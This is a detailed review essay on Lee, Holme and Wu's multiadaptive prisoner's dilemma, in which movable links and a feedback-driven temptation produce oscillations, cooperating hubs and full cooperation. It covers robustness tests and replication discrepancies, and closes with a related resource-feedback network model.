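The model places 10,000 players on a 100 by 100 grid. Each player has fixed links to its nearest neighbours (four in the interior, three on an edge and two in a corner). Each player also owns one movable link, which can lead to any other player. Players therefore have two movable links on average, their own and one owned by someone else, though dozens of others can link to a popular player.

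The fixed links represent family and co-workers, whom people rarely drop. The movable links represent more businesslike contacts, which people choose for what they can gain. Lee and colleagues take this division from the sociological idea of the "strength of weak ties", whose motivating example was how people find new jobs.

Every linked pair plays the weak prisoner's dilemma (R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b). At the start, each player has a random strategy and a movable link to a random partner, and the temptation b equals b₀. No player may link to itself or have two links to the same partner. Each time step runs as follows.

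1. Every player plays with everyone it is linked to and adds up its payoffs.
2. Every player i finds its best-paid neighbour j, counting both fixed and long-range neighbours. If i earns more than j, it changes nothing.
3. Otherwise, with probability 1/(1 + exp[−β(u_j − u_i)]), i copies j's strategy and moves its own movable link to the player at the far end of j's movable link.
4. The temptation changes to b(t + 1) = b(t) + α[ρ(t) − ρ*], where ρ(t) is the cooperator density in the round just played.

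All players update at once, using the payoffs from the same round. The constant ρ* is the neutral level of cooperation, at which b does not change, and α is the strength of the rule feedback. The usual settings are β = 1, ρ* = 1/2 and α = 4.

The formula in step 3 is Szabó and Tőke's, but here players never copy a neighbour who earns less. When the formula is used, the probability of copying is therefore at least one half, and it reaches 95 per cent when the neighbour earns 3 more. Players also consider only their best-paid neighbour, whereas Szabó and Tőke's players consider one picked at random.

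A program has to handle two cases that are easy to miss. Links keep moving after everyone cooperates, so a player must be able to take over a neighbour's contact even when both have the same strategy. Links also keep moving among defectors who all earn nothing, so a player must copy a neighbour with an equal payoff half the time.

*Cooperation, structure and hierarchy in multiadaptive games* (Lee, Holme and Wu, 2011), a longer paper from the same year, lists the algorithm in an appendix, but the list produces a different model. The appendix gives b to each of two cooperators and 1 to a defector who meets a cooperator. This must be a mistake, because a rise in b would then reward cooperation and the feedback would be reinforcing. The appendix also makes copying certain and moves the link to the neighbour with the highest payoff, not to that neighbour's contact. The different link rule may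 be intentional, since the paper's introduction describes the movable link in the same way. The four steps above follow the main description of the model in both papers.

### Why prosperity raises the temptation

Lee and colleagues reason that widespread, stable cooperation builds up common wealth, which raises the stakes of every encounter and the gain from exploiting somebody. In a society in unrest, there is little to take and more reason to cooperate. The feedback is therefore balancing, as on the herders' pasture. They measure prosperity by the cooperator density ρ.

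Lee and colleagues expect this scenario to apply to "a restricted set of social or environmental situations". They chose a linear rule for its simplicity, but mention an alternative in which the temptation changes only once cooperation passes a threshold.

If wealth raises the stakes of every encounter, as in the story behind the rule, two cooperators should also gain more from each other, but in the multiadaptive game their payoff stays at 1 however rich the society becomes. Wealth in this game therefore increases the temptation to exploit others without increasing the reward for mutual cooperation. In Szolnoki and Chen's neighbourhood model, the reward and the temptation rise in the same proportion.

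The rule also determines one result before any simulation begins. Adding up all the changes gives

b(t) = b₀ + α × (the sum of ρ − ρ* over all earlier steps).

If b settles at a steady value, the terms in the sum must shrink to zero, so cooperation must settle at ρ* for any α and any network. A steady population with half cooperators therefore only reflects the choice of ρ* = 1/2. The simulations are needed to find out whether the population reaches a steady state and, if it does, how much temptation it withstands there.

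### From high temptation to full cooperation

This table traces how a high temptation can lead to full cooperation. The densities are invented for illustration, and the values of b follow from the rule with α = 4.

| Step | Temptation b | Cooperator density ρ | Next value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.20 | −1.3 |
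| 4 | −1.3 | 0.60 | −0.9 |
| 5 | −0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 2.9 |

Almost everyone becomes a defector in the first round. An interior player has about six links, half of them to cooperators, so a cooperator earns about 3 and a defector about 10.5. A player copies a neighbour who is that far ahead 99.9 per cent of the time.

Two steps with ρ = 0.05 then lower b from 3.5 to 1.7 and then to −0.1. A defector now loses 0.1 when it meets a cooperator, while two cooperators still earn 1 each. Cooperators next to one another therefore earn the highest payoffs nearby, and their neighbours copy them. b starts to rise again only when more than half the players cooperate, and no defectors are left by the time it passes 1.

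Lee and colleagues describe the simulated runs from b₀ = 3.5 similarly. Cooperation recovers while b is still below 1, and a cooperating hub forms in the meantime. Together, these bring the population to full cooperation before the rule can make defection advantageous again.

The rule also limits how quickly a falling temptation can help cooperators. The temptation b falls fastest when there are almost no cooperators, and even then by less than αρ* per step, which is 2 with the usual settings. From b₀ = 3.5, two such steps are enough to bring b below 1. From b₀ = 7, it takes at least four, and some cooperators have to survive all of them.

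### Three ranges of initial temptation

Lee and colleagues varied b₀ and α, averaged 10,000 runs for each setting, and divided the outcomes into three regions. The examples here are for α = 4.

| Region | Initial temptation | Outcome | Network of movable links |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to about 2 (example: 1.3) | Oscillations die out and half the players cooperate | Players with many links are mostly cooperators, and the largest hubs all are |
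| II | Intermediate (example: 3.5) | All, about half or none cooperate, depending on chance | Very unequal after full cooperation, with a few large hubs |
| III | High (example: 7) | All defect | No large hubs |

In region I, cooperation swings above and below one half for about 50 steps and then settles at one half. The temptation also settles, but not at its initial value. In runs that start at b₀ = 1.3, it ends at about 2.6.

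Runs in region II can end in three ways, and runs with the same b₀ can end differently, so an average over runs can be misleading. If 60 per cent of runs end with all cooperators and 40 per cent with none, the average density of cooperators is 0.6, though no single run has that density. At b₀ = 3.5 the population almost always reaches full cooperation. This becomes less likely as b₀ rises, until region III begins and cooperators always die out.

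Full cooperation is therefore more likely from an initial temptation of 3.5 than from one of 1.3, although cooperation falls further at first. A mild temptation produces small swings that the feedback can correct. A stronger one makes cooperation crash, which lowers b so much that cooperators can take over. If the temptation is stronger still, no cooperators survive the crash, so cooperation cannot recover.

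Stronger feedback helps cooperators survive, but it also makes the swings larger. As α increases, the border of region III moves to a higher b₀, as expected from the limit on how fast b can fall. The border between regions I and II moves down, from near b₀ = 2 when α is at most 3 towards 1 as α approaches 11. With strong feedback, the population is therefore certain to settle at one half for only a narrow range of initial temptations.

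Full cooperation and full defection are both absorbing states, but the temptation keeps changing in both. At every step, it rises by 2 if all cooperate and falls by 2 if all defect. After 100 steps of full defection it would be around −200, which would strongly favour cooperation if any player cooperated. Lee and colleagues advise against reading much into these values, since such states would be temporary in a real system. They add that full cooperation would not be evolutionarily stable if defectors could appear by mutation.

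### How movable links create hubs

All players start with the same opportunities, apart from those on the rim of the grid, yet some end up with dozens of long-range links while most have one or two. Lee and colleagues contrast this result with the usual explanations of social hierarchy, which rely on differences in age, fitness or other characteristics.

Once everyone cooperates, each link pays 1, so a player's payoff is its number of links, and others copy the players with the most links. Lee and colleagues conclude that a player gains new links roughly in proportion to the number it already has, which network researchers call preferential attachment.

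The rule for moving links has a similar effect even when payoffs are equal, because players copy contacts. Suppose 20 movable links lead to one player and two lead to another. If players copied contacts from neighbours chosen at random, the first player would gain new links ten times as often, because ten times as many of the links they could copy lead to it.

In region II, after the population has reached full cooperation, the number of players with k long-range links falls roughly as k to the power −2.7 ± 0.1. There are then about 6.5 times as many players with 10 such links as with 20. Hubs with very many links are rarer than this formula implies.

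Preferential attachment produces such a power law in a network that keeps growing, but the multiadaptive game has a fixed number of players and links. Lee and colleagues argue that links must then also disappear in a way that works against preferential attachment. A later model, in *Emergent scale-free networks* (Lynn, Holmes and Palmer, 2024), suggests that the condition need not be so strict. It repeatedly picks a random player, detaches all its links, and reattaches each one to a new player, by preferential attachment with probability p and at random otherwise. The network settles into a power law with exponent 1 + 1/p, even though the model does not single out poorly connected players for losses.

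By this formula, an exponent of 2.7 corresponds to p ≈ 0.59, which means that attachment is preferential slightly more often than it is random. The comparison is rough because players in the multiadaptive game move one link at a time, but it does show that large hubs can form in a network of constant size without planning or differences in talent.

When everyone defects, every player's payoff is zero, however many links they have. Players therefore have no reason to prefer a well-connected player's contacts, and links move at random. Lee and colleagues describe the resulting degree distribution as Poisson, the bell-like pattern of a random network. For b₀ = 7, however, they fit the upper tail with a sum of an exponential and a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than a Poisson distribution. The network is thus much more equal after full defection than after full cooperation, but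 it may not be fully random.

### Why the largest hubs cooperate

In region I, cooperators and defectors are equally common overall, but cooperators are more common among well-connected players. In the runs from b₀ = 1.3, cooperators outnumbered defectors at every degree from three upwards, and every player with at least 77 long-range links cooperated. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in runs from b₀ = 1.1, where every player with at least 41 links cooperated.

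Suppose, for illustration, that a hub has 50 links, half of them to cooperators, and that b is 2.6. If the hub cooperates, it earns 25. A defector with six links earns only 15.6 even if all its partners cooperate. Any ordinary defector linked to the hub is therefore likely to copy it, and each one that does raises the hub's payoff by 1. The hub also helps the cooperators around it stay cooperators, because they look to the neighbour with the highest payoff, which is a cooperator.

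If the hub defects, it earns 65 at first, and its neighbours copy that too. But each neighbour who switches to defection reduces the hub's payoff by 2.6. Once all of them have switched, the hub earns nothing and will copy a neighbour as soon as one earns more. A cooperating hub, by contrast, earns more as its neighbours copy it.

Hubs have the same effect on networks whose links never move. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of such models, describes how a cooperator at the centre of a large neighbourhood eventually obtains the highest payoff and becomes the player others follow. Cooperation was most frequent among players with many links. In the multiadaptive game, the players' behaviour also creates the hubs, so cooperation and hubs can strengthen each other. Lee and colleagues compare the varied outcomes in region II to a power struggle between hubs, which cooperators win at some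 initial temptations and defectors win at others.

Hubs are also linked to other hubs more often in region II than in the other two regions. Lee and colleagues measured this by the correlation between the degrees of linked players.

They see a further sign of hierarchy in the clustering coefficient, the share of possible links among a player's contacts that exist. If a player has 10 contacts, 45 links are possible among them, and nine existing links would give a coefficient of 0.2. In the simulations with high b₀, the coefficient fell roughly as 1/k, so a player with twice as many links had about half the clustering. *Hierarchical Organization in Complex Networks* interprets this pattern as evidence of a hierarchy in which players with few links belong to tight groups and hubs connect the groups. Traditional network models do not show this pattern.

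The pattern is weaker evidence for nested groups in this model than it would be in a denser network. If each player owns exactly one movable link, as the rules require, every connected part of the long-range network has as many links as players. Each part therefore contains only one closed loop, so no player can belong to more than one triangle. A player with 10 contacts can have at most one link among them, which gives a clustering coefficient of at most 1/45, or about 0.02. A coefficient that falls as 1/k would have to come from better-connected players being more likely to be in a triangle, rather than from hubs joining many tight groups. The evidence for hubs is unaffected because it rests on the degrees.

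### What the well-mixed equations predict

To explain the oscillations, Lee and colleagues replace the grid and the movable links with a well-mixed population. A cooperator then earns ρ on average and a defector bρ, so the advantage of cooperating is ρ(1 − b). The replicator equation multiplies this by ρ(1 − ρ), and the temptation follows the same rule as before:

dρ/dt = ρ²(1 − ρ)(1 − b),

db/dt = α(ρ − ρ*).

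When b is above 1, cooperation falls. Once cooperation is below ρ*, b falls as well, and when b drops below 1, cooperation recovers. When cooperation passes ρ*, b rises and the cycle repeats. This explains why the population oscillates, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the equations cannot explain why it then settles into a steady state near ρ*. They never saw lasting oscillations in their simulations.

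The equations in fact rule out any settling down. A short calculation, which is not in either paper, shows that the quantity

V = α[(1 − ρ*) ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) + ρ*/ρ] + (b − 1)²/2

never changes. The rate at which the square bracket changes with ρ is (ρ − ρ*)/[ρ²(1 − ρ)]. Multiplying this by dρ/dt cancels the denominator, so the first term of V changes over time at the rate α(ρ − ρ*)(1 − b). The second term changes at the rate (b − 1) × db/dt, which is α(ρ − ρ*)(b − 1). The two rates add up to zero.

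The bracket is smallest at ρ = ρ* and grows without limit as ρ approaches 0 or 1, while the last term is smallest at b = 1. A path with constant V is therefore a closed loop around the point ρ = ρ*, b = 1. A population that starts at this point stays there, and any other mixed population circles it forever. The loops resemble those in Weitz and colleagues' symmetric pasture model. With α = 4 and ρ* = 1/2, a small loop takes about 8.9 time units.

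Since V is constant, it also gives the size of each loop. When half the population starts as cooperators, the predictions compare with the simulations as follows.

| Initial b | Range of b in the equations | Range of ρ in the equations | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 45% to 55% | Half cooperate, b settles at about 2.6 |
| 3.5 | −1.5 to 3.5 | 20% to 92% | Almost always all cooperate |
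| 7 | −5 to 7 | 7% to 99.995% | All defect |

The equations' predictions are wrong in every row. In the first row, b should never rise above its initial value of 1.3, but in the simulations it settles at 2.6. That value cannot be an average over a cycle of the equations either. Both variables return to their starting values after a complete cycle, so b averages exactly 1 and ρ averages exactly ρ*.

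Conserved quantities of this kind are common in simplified models. Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues (2020) prove in *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* that a large class of zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, has them even when the game changes with the players. From almost every starting point, these games return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. The proof does not cover Lee and colleagues' equations, in which b is an unbounded number and cooperators can gain together, but the behaviour is similar.

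### What the equations leave out

The damping and the absorbing outcomes must come from features the equations omit: discrete time steps, a finite number of players, players copying their best-paid neighbour, and the network.

Separate time steps make the swings larger. When the equations are applied one whole step at a time, with α = 4, small swings around ρ = 1/2 and b = 1 grow by about 22 per cent per step. If half the population cooperates at the start, any b above 5 removes all the cooperators in the first step. In the smooth equations, a population that starts at b = 7 never has fewer than 7 per cent cooperators, because b falls while cooperation is still declining. The stepped version shows how cooperators can die out before the temptation has had time to fall, but its threshold of 5 does not predict where region III begins, because the simulated players copy neighbours and do not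 follow the replicator equation.

Similar differences arise when payoffs are fixed. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three step-by-step models that all lead to the replicator equation when the steps are small. In its congestion games, where an option becomes less attractive as more players choose it, the replicator equation always converges, but the model in which players imitate one another can converge, become unstable or turn chaotic when the steps are large.

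A strategy that nearly disappears in the equations can die out permanently in a finite population. In the loop that starts at b = 7, the share of defectors falls to 0.0045 per cent before it recovers. That is less than half a player among 10,000, so in a simulation defection would probably die out at that point. The simulated populations that start at b = 7 never reach it, because they end with no cooperators.

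The oscillations in region I more likely die out because of the network, since neither time steps nor small numbers explain the decay. The Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey are a close parallel, as they also have a conserved quantity and closed loops. Täuber (2024), in *Stochastic spatial Lotka-Volterra predator-prey models*, explains that the quantity is constant only in the well-mixed equations. When individual predators and prey move and meet at random on a grid, the quantity varies and the oscillations are slightly damped. The oscillations are also smaller on larger grids, because different places are at different stages of the cycle and partly cancel out.

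The parallel supports the idea that local structure can damp a cycle, but the mechanism may differ. Predators affect only the prey near them, whereas all players in the multiadaptive game face the same b. Changes in b therefore affect distant groups of cooperators at the same time, which should make it harder for those groups to grow and shrink at different times.

The final temptation of 2.6 gives a rough idea of how much the network helps cooperators. Suppose that cooperators and defectors are equally numerous and earn the same on average. The links between cooperators must then bring in as much as defectors take from cooperators. If a share q of cooperators' links lead to other cooperators, this requires q = b(1 − q), or

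q = b/(1 + b).

In a well-mixed population with half cooperators, q is 1/2 and b must be 1. At b = 2.6, q is about 72 per cent. This holds even if some players have far more links than others, as long as average payoffs are equal. The simulated players copy their best-paid neighbour rather than the average, so 72 per cent is only an estimate of the clustering in the model.

Clustering alone would only move the centre of the loops from b = 1 to b = 2.6. The swings die out only if the protection also varies with the level of cooperation. Let B(ρ) be the temptation at which cooperators and defectors do equally well, and replace 1 − b in the first equation with B(ρ) − b. The steady state is then stable if B falls as ρ rises, meaning that the network protects cooperators better when they are scarce than when they are common. It is unstable if B rises with ρ. The stable case is plausible because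 the cooperators who survive a crash are likely to have cooperating neighbours or a link to a cooperating hub. Recording q at each step of a simulation would test this.

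## What the simulated result depends on

In their longer 2011 paper, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the multiadaptive game one part at a time and then changed it to see which results held. A steady state in which half the players cooperated persisted under most of the changes. Full cooperation required both local and long-range links, and it disappeared under several modest changes to how players update.

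### Full cooperation without movable links

Lee and colleagues started with a grid without long-range links, where the temptation b responds to the level of cooperation. They then gave every player one fixed long-range link to a random partner. In the full model, the long-range links can move. The results below are for a feedback strength of α = 4.

| Version | Initial temptations from which half the players always end up cooperating | Outcomes at higher initial temptations |
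|---|---|---|
| Grid only | Below about 4 | Half or none cooperate |
| Grid and fixed random links | Up to about 1.2 | All, half or none cooperate (almost always all between 3 and 4) |
| Grid and movable links | Up to about 2 | All, half or none cooperate (almost always all at 3.5) |

The second row contradicts Lee and colleagues' claim in the first paper that cooperation stays at an intermediate level without network dynamics. The claim is true of the grid alone, but fixed random links are enough for full cooperation. They also wrote that a power-law degree distribution emerges in the same case, which cannot happen if links never move, so the passage may describe the version with movable links and fixed payoffs.

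Movable links are still needed for large hubs to form, and they widen the range in which cooperation settles at one half. Cooperation in the full model also survives more temptation in the steady state. Runs on the grid alone that started at b₀ = 2.5 settled at b ≈ 1.2, while runs of the full model that started at b₀ = 1.3 settled at b ≈ 2.6. The earlier estimate, q = b/(1 + b), implies that about 55 per cent of cooperators' links lead to other cooperators on the grid and about 72 per cent in the full model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of moving links, because players in the full model also have more links.

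Lee and colleagues suggest that random links help because they shorten the distances between players, which gives groups of cooperators and defectors more points of contact. A more specific explanation is that once cooperators recover from a crash and make up more than half the players, they have only a few steps to convert the last defector before b passes 1 again (three in the run traced in the previous section). On the grid alone, the edge of a cooperating cluster can advance by only one player per step, so two clusters more than six players apart cannot close the gap in three steps. Long-range links let cooperation start in many places at once.

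The result also depends on the local links. Lee and colleagues removed each one with probability p, set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. At α = 4, full cooperation disappeared at p = 0.5 and above. The square grid's percolation threshold is p = 0.5, the point at which the remaining local links no longer connect the grid from side to side. But no values between 0.3 and 0.5 were tested, so full cooperation could have been lost anywhere in that range. Removing half the local links also cuts an interior player's average number of links from six to four, so the test cannot separate the effect of a broken grid from that of fewer partners.

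### Larger populations and reversed feedback

In larger populations, cooperators survive higher initial temptations (b₀). Lee and colleagues compared grids with sides of L = 16, 64 and 256. As L grew, the border between regions I and II levelled off at about b₀ = 2, while the border of region III, where everyone ends up defecting, rose as 0.70 ln L. This formula must describe only how fast the border rises, because at L = 100 it gives b₀ = 3.2, but full cooperation is almost certain at b₀ = 3.5.

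A rough calculation suggests why the growth is logarithmic. Suppose a fixed fraction of the cooperators survives each round with a high temptation. The number of rounds before the last cooperator disappears then grows with the logarithm of the population, and b falls by almost 2 in each of those rounds. Raising the border by 1 requires about 17 times as many players. If the pattern continues beyond the sizes tested, any initial temptation leaves region III once the population is large enough. Full defection at b₀ = 7 is therefore partly due to having only 10,000 players.

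Lee and colleagues also considered a negative α, for which the rule feedback is reinforcing. From ordinary starting points, everyone should end up defecting, because b rises as cooperation falls. They found an exception when 99 per cent of players cooperate at the start, b₀ is 1.01 and α is −4. The first step then lowers b to −0.95, and the population reaches full cooperation.

### When defectors appear after full cooperation

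Full cooperation is an absorbing state only as long as nobody can start defecting again. To see what happens when players can, Lee and colleagues switched some players' strategies, regardless of payoffs, in populations that had reached full cooperation from b₀ = 3.5.

| Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|
| The largest hub switches every 100 steps | The population alternates between full defection and full cooperation |
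| A random player switches every 100 steps | Cooperation moves to about one half |
| Each player switches with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶ per step | Cooperation fluctuates around one half |

With 10,000 players, the last disturbance amounts to one switch every 50 steps on average, which is enough to end full cooperation. Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that full cooperation is stable if the hubs are, but in the second and third rows about half the players end up defecting. Most switches affect players with few links, and cooperating hubs then only keep defection from taking over completely.

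The result for the largest hub has a precedent in a model with changing links. *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) describes an earlier study in which attacks on the best cooperating hubs set off avalanches that destroyed the social structure.

These tests are hard to reproduce from the published description, because b keeps rising under full cooperation and is about 200 after 100 steps. A lone defector with six cooperating neighbours would then earn about 1,200, far more than a cooperating hub with 100 links, and defection should spread everywhere even when it starts from a randomly chosen player. At b = 3.5 the same defector would earn 21, and a moderately large hub could keep its neighbours cooperating. The reported results fit a lower b better, so the simulations may have capped or reset b, but Lee and colleagues mention neither for these runs.

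### Does everyone have to update at once?

All players in the multiadaptive game update simultaneously. Since 1993, researchers have disputed whether simultaneous updating can produce cooperation by itself. That year, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance repeated Nowak and May's spatial game, starting with one defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators. With simultaneous updating, both strategies persisted in a symmetrical pattern. When players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations.

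Huberman and Glance argued that people in most social groups act at different times and on imperfect or outdated information. They also tested whether simultaneous updating could represent such delays. When players updated one at a time but used old scores, longer delays led to more cooperation, though the dynamics still differed from those of simultaneous updating.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperators and defectors can also coexist when players update one at a time. Later work mostly supports them. According to the review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), several studies found Nowak and May's conclusions robust, while others traced the collapse of cooperation to particular payoffs or to players' short memory. The timing of updates matters in a limited range of payoffs, mostly those of snowdrift games, and Huberman and Glance's game lies in that range. *Effect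 of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) adds that one-at-a-time updating can raise or lower cooperation in snowdrift games.

The timing of updates can therefore change a result, but that does not make all spatial cooperation an artefact. In *Boosting cooperation by involving extortion in spatial Prisoner's dilemma* (2014), players become dissatisfied if their payoffs fall short of an aspiration level. A moderate aspiration level helped cooperators when everyone updated simultaneously but hurt them when players updated one at a time. With simultaneous updating, a cluster of dissatisfied defectors can switch together and form a large cluster of cooperators.

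The multiadaptive game is also sensitive to the update procedure. Full cooperation disappeared when Lee and colleagues went through the players in random order, letting each one update its strategy and link and readjusting b immediately afterwards. They suggest this happened because players then act on more recent information and because the procedure in effect slows strategy changes relative to link changes.

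The test changes the speed of feedback as well as the order of updating. If the temptation b moves by α(ρ − ρ*) after every player, it can move 10,000 times in what used to be one step. Suppose that b starts at 3.5 and every player who updates becomes a defector. Then b falls below 1 after about 160 players have updated, when 49 per cent of the population still cooperates, so the deep crash that precedes full cooperation in the original model never happens. Dividing α by 10,000, or adjusting b once per round, would separate the effect of timing from that of faster feedback. Lee and colleagues mention no such correction.

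Which timing is more realistic depends on the population. *Effects of Space in 2 × 2 Games* associates simultaneous updating with non-overlapping generations and one-at-a-time updating with overlapping ones. Lee and colleagues likewise justify simultaneous updating by treating a time step as a generation, and add that it can suit social systems whose processes run at similar speeds. But people who revise their habits and contacts equally often need not do so at the same moment, so this justification fits annual insects better than the families and business contacts that motivate the model.

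### Softer copying and faster links

When Lee and colleagues also allowed players to copy lower earners, full cooperation disappeared. Instead, cooperation alternated between higher and lower levels as b₀ increased, and in some ranges of b₀ well over half the players cooperated. Full cooperation also disappeared when each player compared itself with a random neighbour instead of its best-paid one.

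They attribute the second result to slower link changes, since players take longer to find a profitable neighbour. This conflicts with their finding, described below, that slow links do not prevent full cooperation. A more likely reason is the short time available to convert the last defectors. Under the original rule, a defector whose best-paid neighbour is a cooperator earning 5 more has a 99.3 per cent chance of switching. Of 1,000 such defectors, about seven remain after one step and probably none after two. If each defector instead picks a random neighbour, and half its neighbours defect, about 500 of the 1,000 remain after one step.

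But slow copying cannot be the whole explanation. In the original model, lowering β reduces the chance of copying a neighbour with a higher payoff towards one half. Lee and colleagues found that full cooperation then occurred at higher initial temptations too. Slower copying may let more cooperators survive the crash and allow more time for b to fall and cooperation to recover.

The result also depends on how fast links change relative to strategies. In their first paper, Lee and colleagues reported that full cooperation almost never occurred when links changed 100 times as often as strategies, but that their conclusions held when strategies changed faster than links. In the follow-up, they used separate values of β for copying strategies and moving links. Full cooperation survived when β was 1 for strategies and 0.01 for links, and disappeared when the values were reversed.

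In that second test, a hundredfold difference in β produces at most a twofold difference in speed, because both probabilities lie between one half and one. Even this difference was enough to eliminate full cooperation.

This may be because separate probabilities break the connection between copying a strategy and taking over a contact. In the original model, a player who takes over a successful cooperator's contact also becomes a cooperator. If the two decisions are independent and the payoff gap is large, about half of all link moves in the fast-link test leave the player's strategy unchanged. Defectors can then take over a cooperator's contacts and continue to defect. In the fast-strategy test, this almost never happens.

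The review *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* describes a public goods model with a similar dependence. Letting players leave groups of defectors could produce full cooperation, but not when link changes were decoupled from strategy changes. Fast link changes do help cooperators in the model of Santos and colleagues, where players try to leave defectors. In the multiadaptive game, players instead move towards the contacts of successful players, whether or not those contacts cooperate.

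### What a replication would have to settle

The follow-up's appendix reverses the payoffs in the main text, one discrepancy that the published results can resolve. With the appendix's payoffs and a temptation of b₀ = 7, cooperators would earn far more than defectors from the first round, and the population should quickly reach full cooperation. Lee and colleagues report full defection at that value, so they must have used the main text's payoffs.

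The effect of capping the temptation, b, is less clear. In the first paper, Lee and colleagues write that restricting b to the range −4 to 4, or any wider range, leaves the conclusions unchanged, but that region II can vanish under a tighter cap. In the follow-up, a cap of 5 makes little difference, but region III disappears under any tighter cap.

Simple arithmetic supports the disappearance of region III. If b₀ is 7 and only 5 per cent of players cooperate after the first round, b stays above 1 for five rounds without a cap but for only three rounds with a cap of 3, which gives cooperators a better chance of surviving. A tight lower limit should also make full cooperation less likely, because b has less far to climb before defection is advantageous again. Half cooperation could then replace both extreme outcomes, in which case each paper would describe part of the effect. But Lee and colleagues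 also write in the follow-up that full cooperation becomes less likely as the cap is raised, which suggests the opposite. Reporting how often runs end with all, half or no cooperators at each cap would settle the matter.

Separate counts would also help in interpreting region I, which Lee and colleagues identify by an average cooperator density within 0.005 of one half. If half the runs ended in full cooperation and half in full defection, the average would meet this criterion even though no run settled at one half.

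The papers also disagree about how stronger feedback (a higher α) moves the border of region III. Lee and colleagues state in the first paper that the border rises, but a sentence about the full model in the follow-up says it falls. A rise is more plausible, because stronger feedback brings a high temptation down faster. The follow-up also swaps the labels of the two β values partway through its account of relative speeds, so a replication should name them by what they control. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) stresses that authors need to describe their updating scheme precisely so that others can reproduce their results.

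No independent replication of the multiadaptive game appears to have been published. According to *Adaptive Dynamical Networks*, research on games in adaptive networks declined sharply after 2010, and many of the models have never been analysed with the methods developed since. The most similar recent model, in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, also has balancing feedback. Its players update one at a time, and cooperation still settles at intermediate levels on sparse networks, so intermediate cooperation does not require simultaneous updating. Its links never move, so the multiadaptive game's hubs and its route to full cooperation remain untested.

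## Shared resources and changing social ties in one model

In the multiadaptive game of Lee and colleagues, a simple formula sets the temptation to defect. A few other models with changing ties instead use a resource that grows and can run out. These models cannot confirm or refute the game's results, because their resource users follow different rules from its players, but they help to separate the effects of feedback from those of the rules for copying and linking.

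### Users who respond to scarcity

Saeedian, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling co-evolution of resource feedback and social network dynamics in human-environmental systems*, describe a resource that all users share, such as a common pasture. Its stock R follows

dR/dt = R(1 − R) − R[e_C x + e_D(1 − x)],

where x is the share of cooperators, e_C is the total harvest rate if everyone cooperates, and e_D is the rate if everyone defects. Without harvesting, the stock settles at 1. Since e_C is below 1 and e_D is at least 1, a population of cooperators preserves the resource and a population of defectors exhausts it.

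The main simulations use e_C = 0.9 and e_D = 1.9, which reduces the equation to dR/dt = R(x − 0.9 − R). The resource survives only if more than 90 per cent of users cooperate, because the cooperators' own harvest leaves little for defectors to take.

Users do not compare payoffs. They tend to cooperate when the resource is scarce and to defect when it is plentiful, which Saeedian and colleagues call a "very optimistic assumption". Let r be the stock as a fraction of its level under full cooperation. In the version without social ties, a randomly chosen user becomes a defector with probability r and a cooperator otherwise, so

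dx/dt = 1 − r − x.

This balancing feedback always preserves some of the resource. With the harvest rates above, about 91 per cent of users cooperate and r is about 9 per cent. That is less than 1 per cent of the unharvested stock. Saeedian and colleagues count any positive stock as sustainable, but acknowledge that random fluctuations could make the resource collapse.

### How friendly and hostile ties freeze behaviour

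In the other two versions, users belong to a random network in which each tie is friendly or hostile. A tie is satisfying if it is friendly and joins users with the same strategy, or hostile and joins users with different strategies. Each update picks a tie at random. If the tie is satisfying, nothing happens. Otherwise, the outcome in the left-hand column below occurs with probability r and the outcome in the right-hand column with probability 1 − r.

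| Unsatisfying tie | More likely when the resource is plentiful | More likely when it is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Two hostile cooperators | One of them defects | The tie turns friendly |
| Two hostile defectors | The tie turns friendly | One of them cooperates |
| A friendly cooperator and defector | The cooperator defects | The defector cooperates or the tie turns hostile, with equal chances |

The table gives the rules for the version in which ties can change. When ties are fixed, nothing happens in the cases where the table shows a hostile tie turning friendly, and the defector in the last row always cooperates when the right-hand outcome occurs.

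In simulations with up to 4,000 users, the resource ran out when users had few ties and survived when they had many. When ties could change, the transition occurred at an average of about 5 ties per user at these harvest rates. The transition was similar but more gradual when ties were fixed. The result hardly depended on the initial stock or the initial share of cooperators.

Having few ties is harmful because users stop responding to the resource once all their ties are satisfying. Two friendly defectors, for example, keep defecting however scarce it becomes. Once every tie is satisfying, the population is frozen in an absorbing state. If it freezes with 80 per cent cooperators, the total harvest rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 1.9 × 0.2 = 1.1. The resource can grow at a rate of at most 1, so it runs out.

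Additional ties make freezing less likely. When a user changes strategy, its satisfying ties become unsatisfying and its unsatisfying ties become satisfying, so in a dense network each change tends to cause others. The average time to freeze grows logarithmically with population size below the critical degree and exponentially above it. Above the critical degree, a large population keeps responding to the resource much as users without ties do.

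The resource can survive freezing. A population that freezes with 95 per cent cooperators keeps the stock at half its level under full cooperation, compared with 9 per cent for users without ties. This may explain why the stock in larger populations peaked near the critical degree and then fell to a plateau as ties increased. Saeedian and colleagues attribute the high stocks near that point to strong fluctuations and finite population size.

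The timing of updates complicates the comparison between sparse and dense networks. Each tie is selected for an update about once per unit of the resource's time, so a user with 12 ties has three times as many chances to change as a user with four. Increasing the number of ties in the simulations therefore also increases how fast behaviour can change.

### Two camps, and what the model leaves out

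A frozen population that still contains both strategies consists of two camps, with friendly ties within each camp and hostile ties between them. This follows from the definition of a satisfying tie, so only the sizes of the camps have to be found by simulation. Saeedian and colleagues measure polarization as twice the fraction of all ties that are hostile ties between a cooperator and a defector. Polarization was higher in populations that had exhausted their resource.

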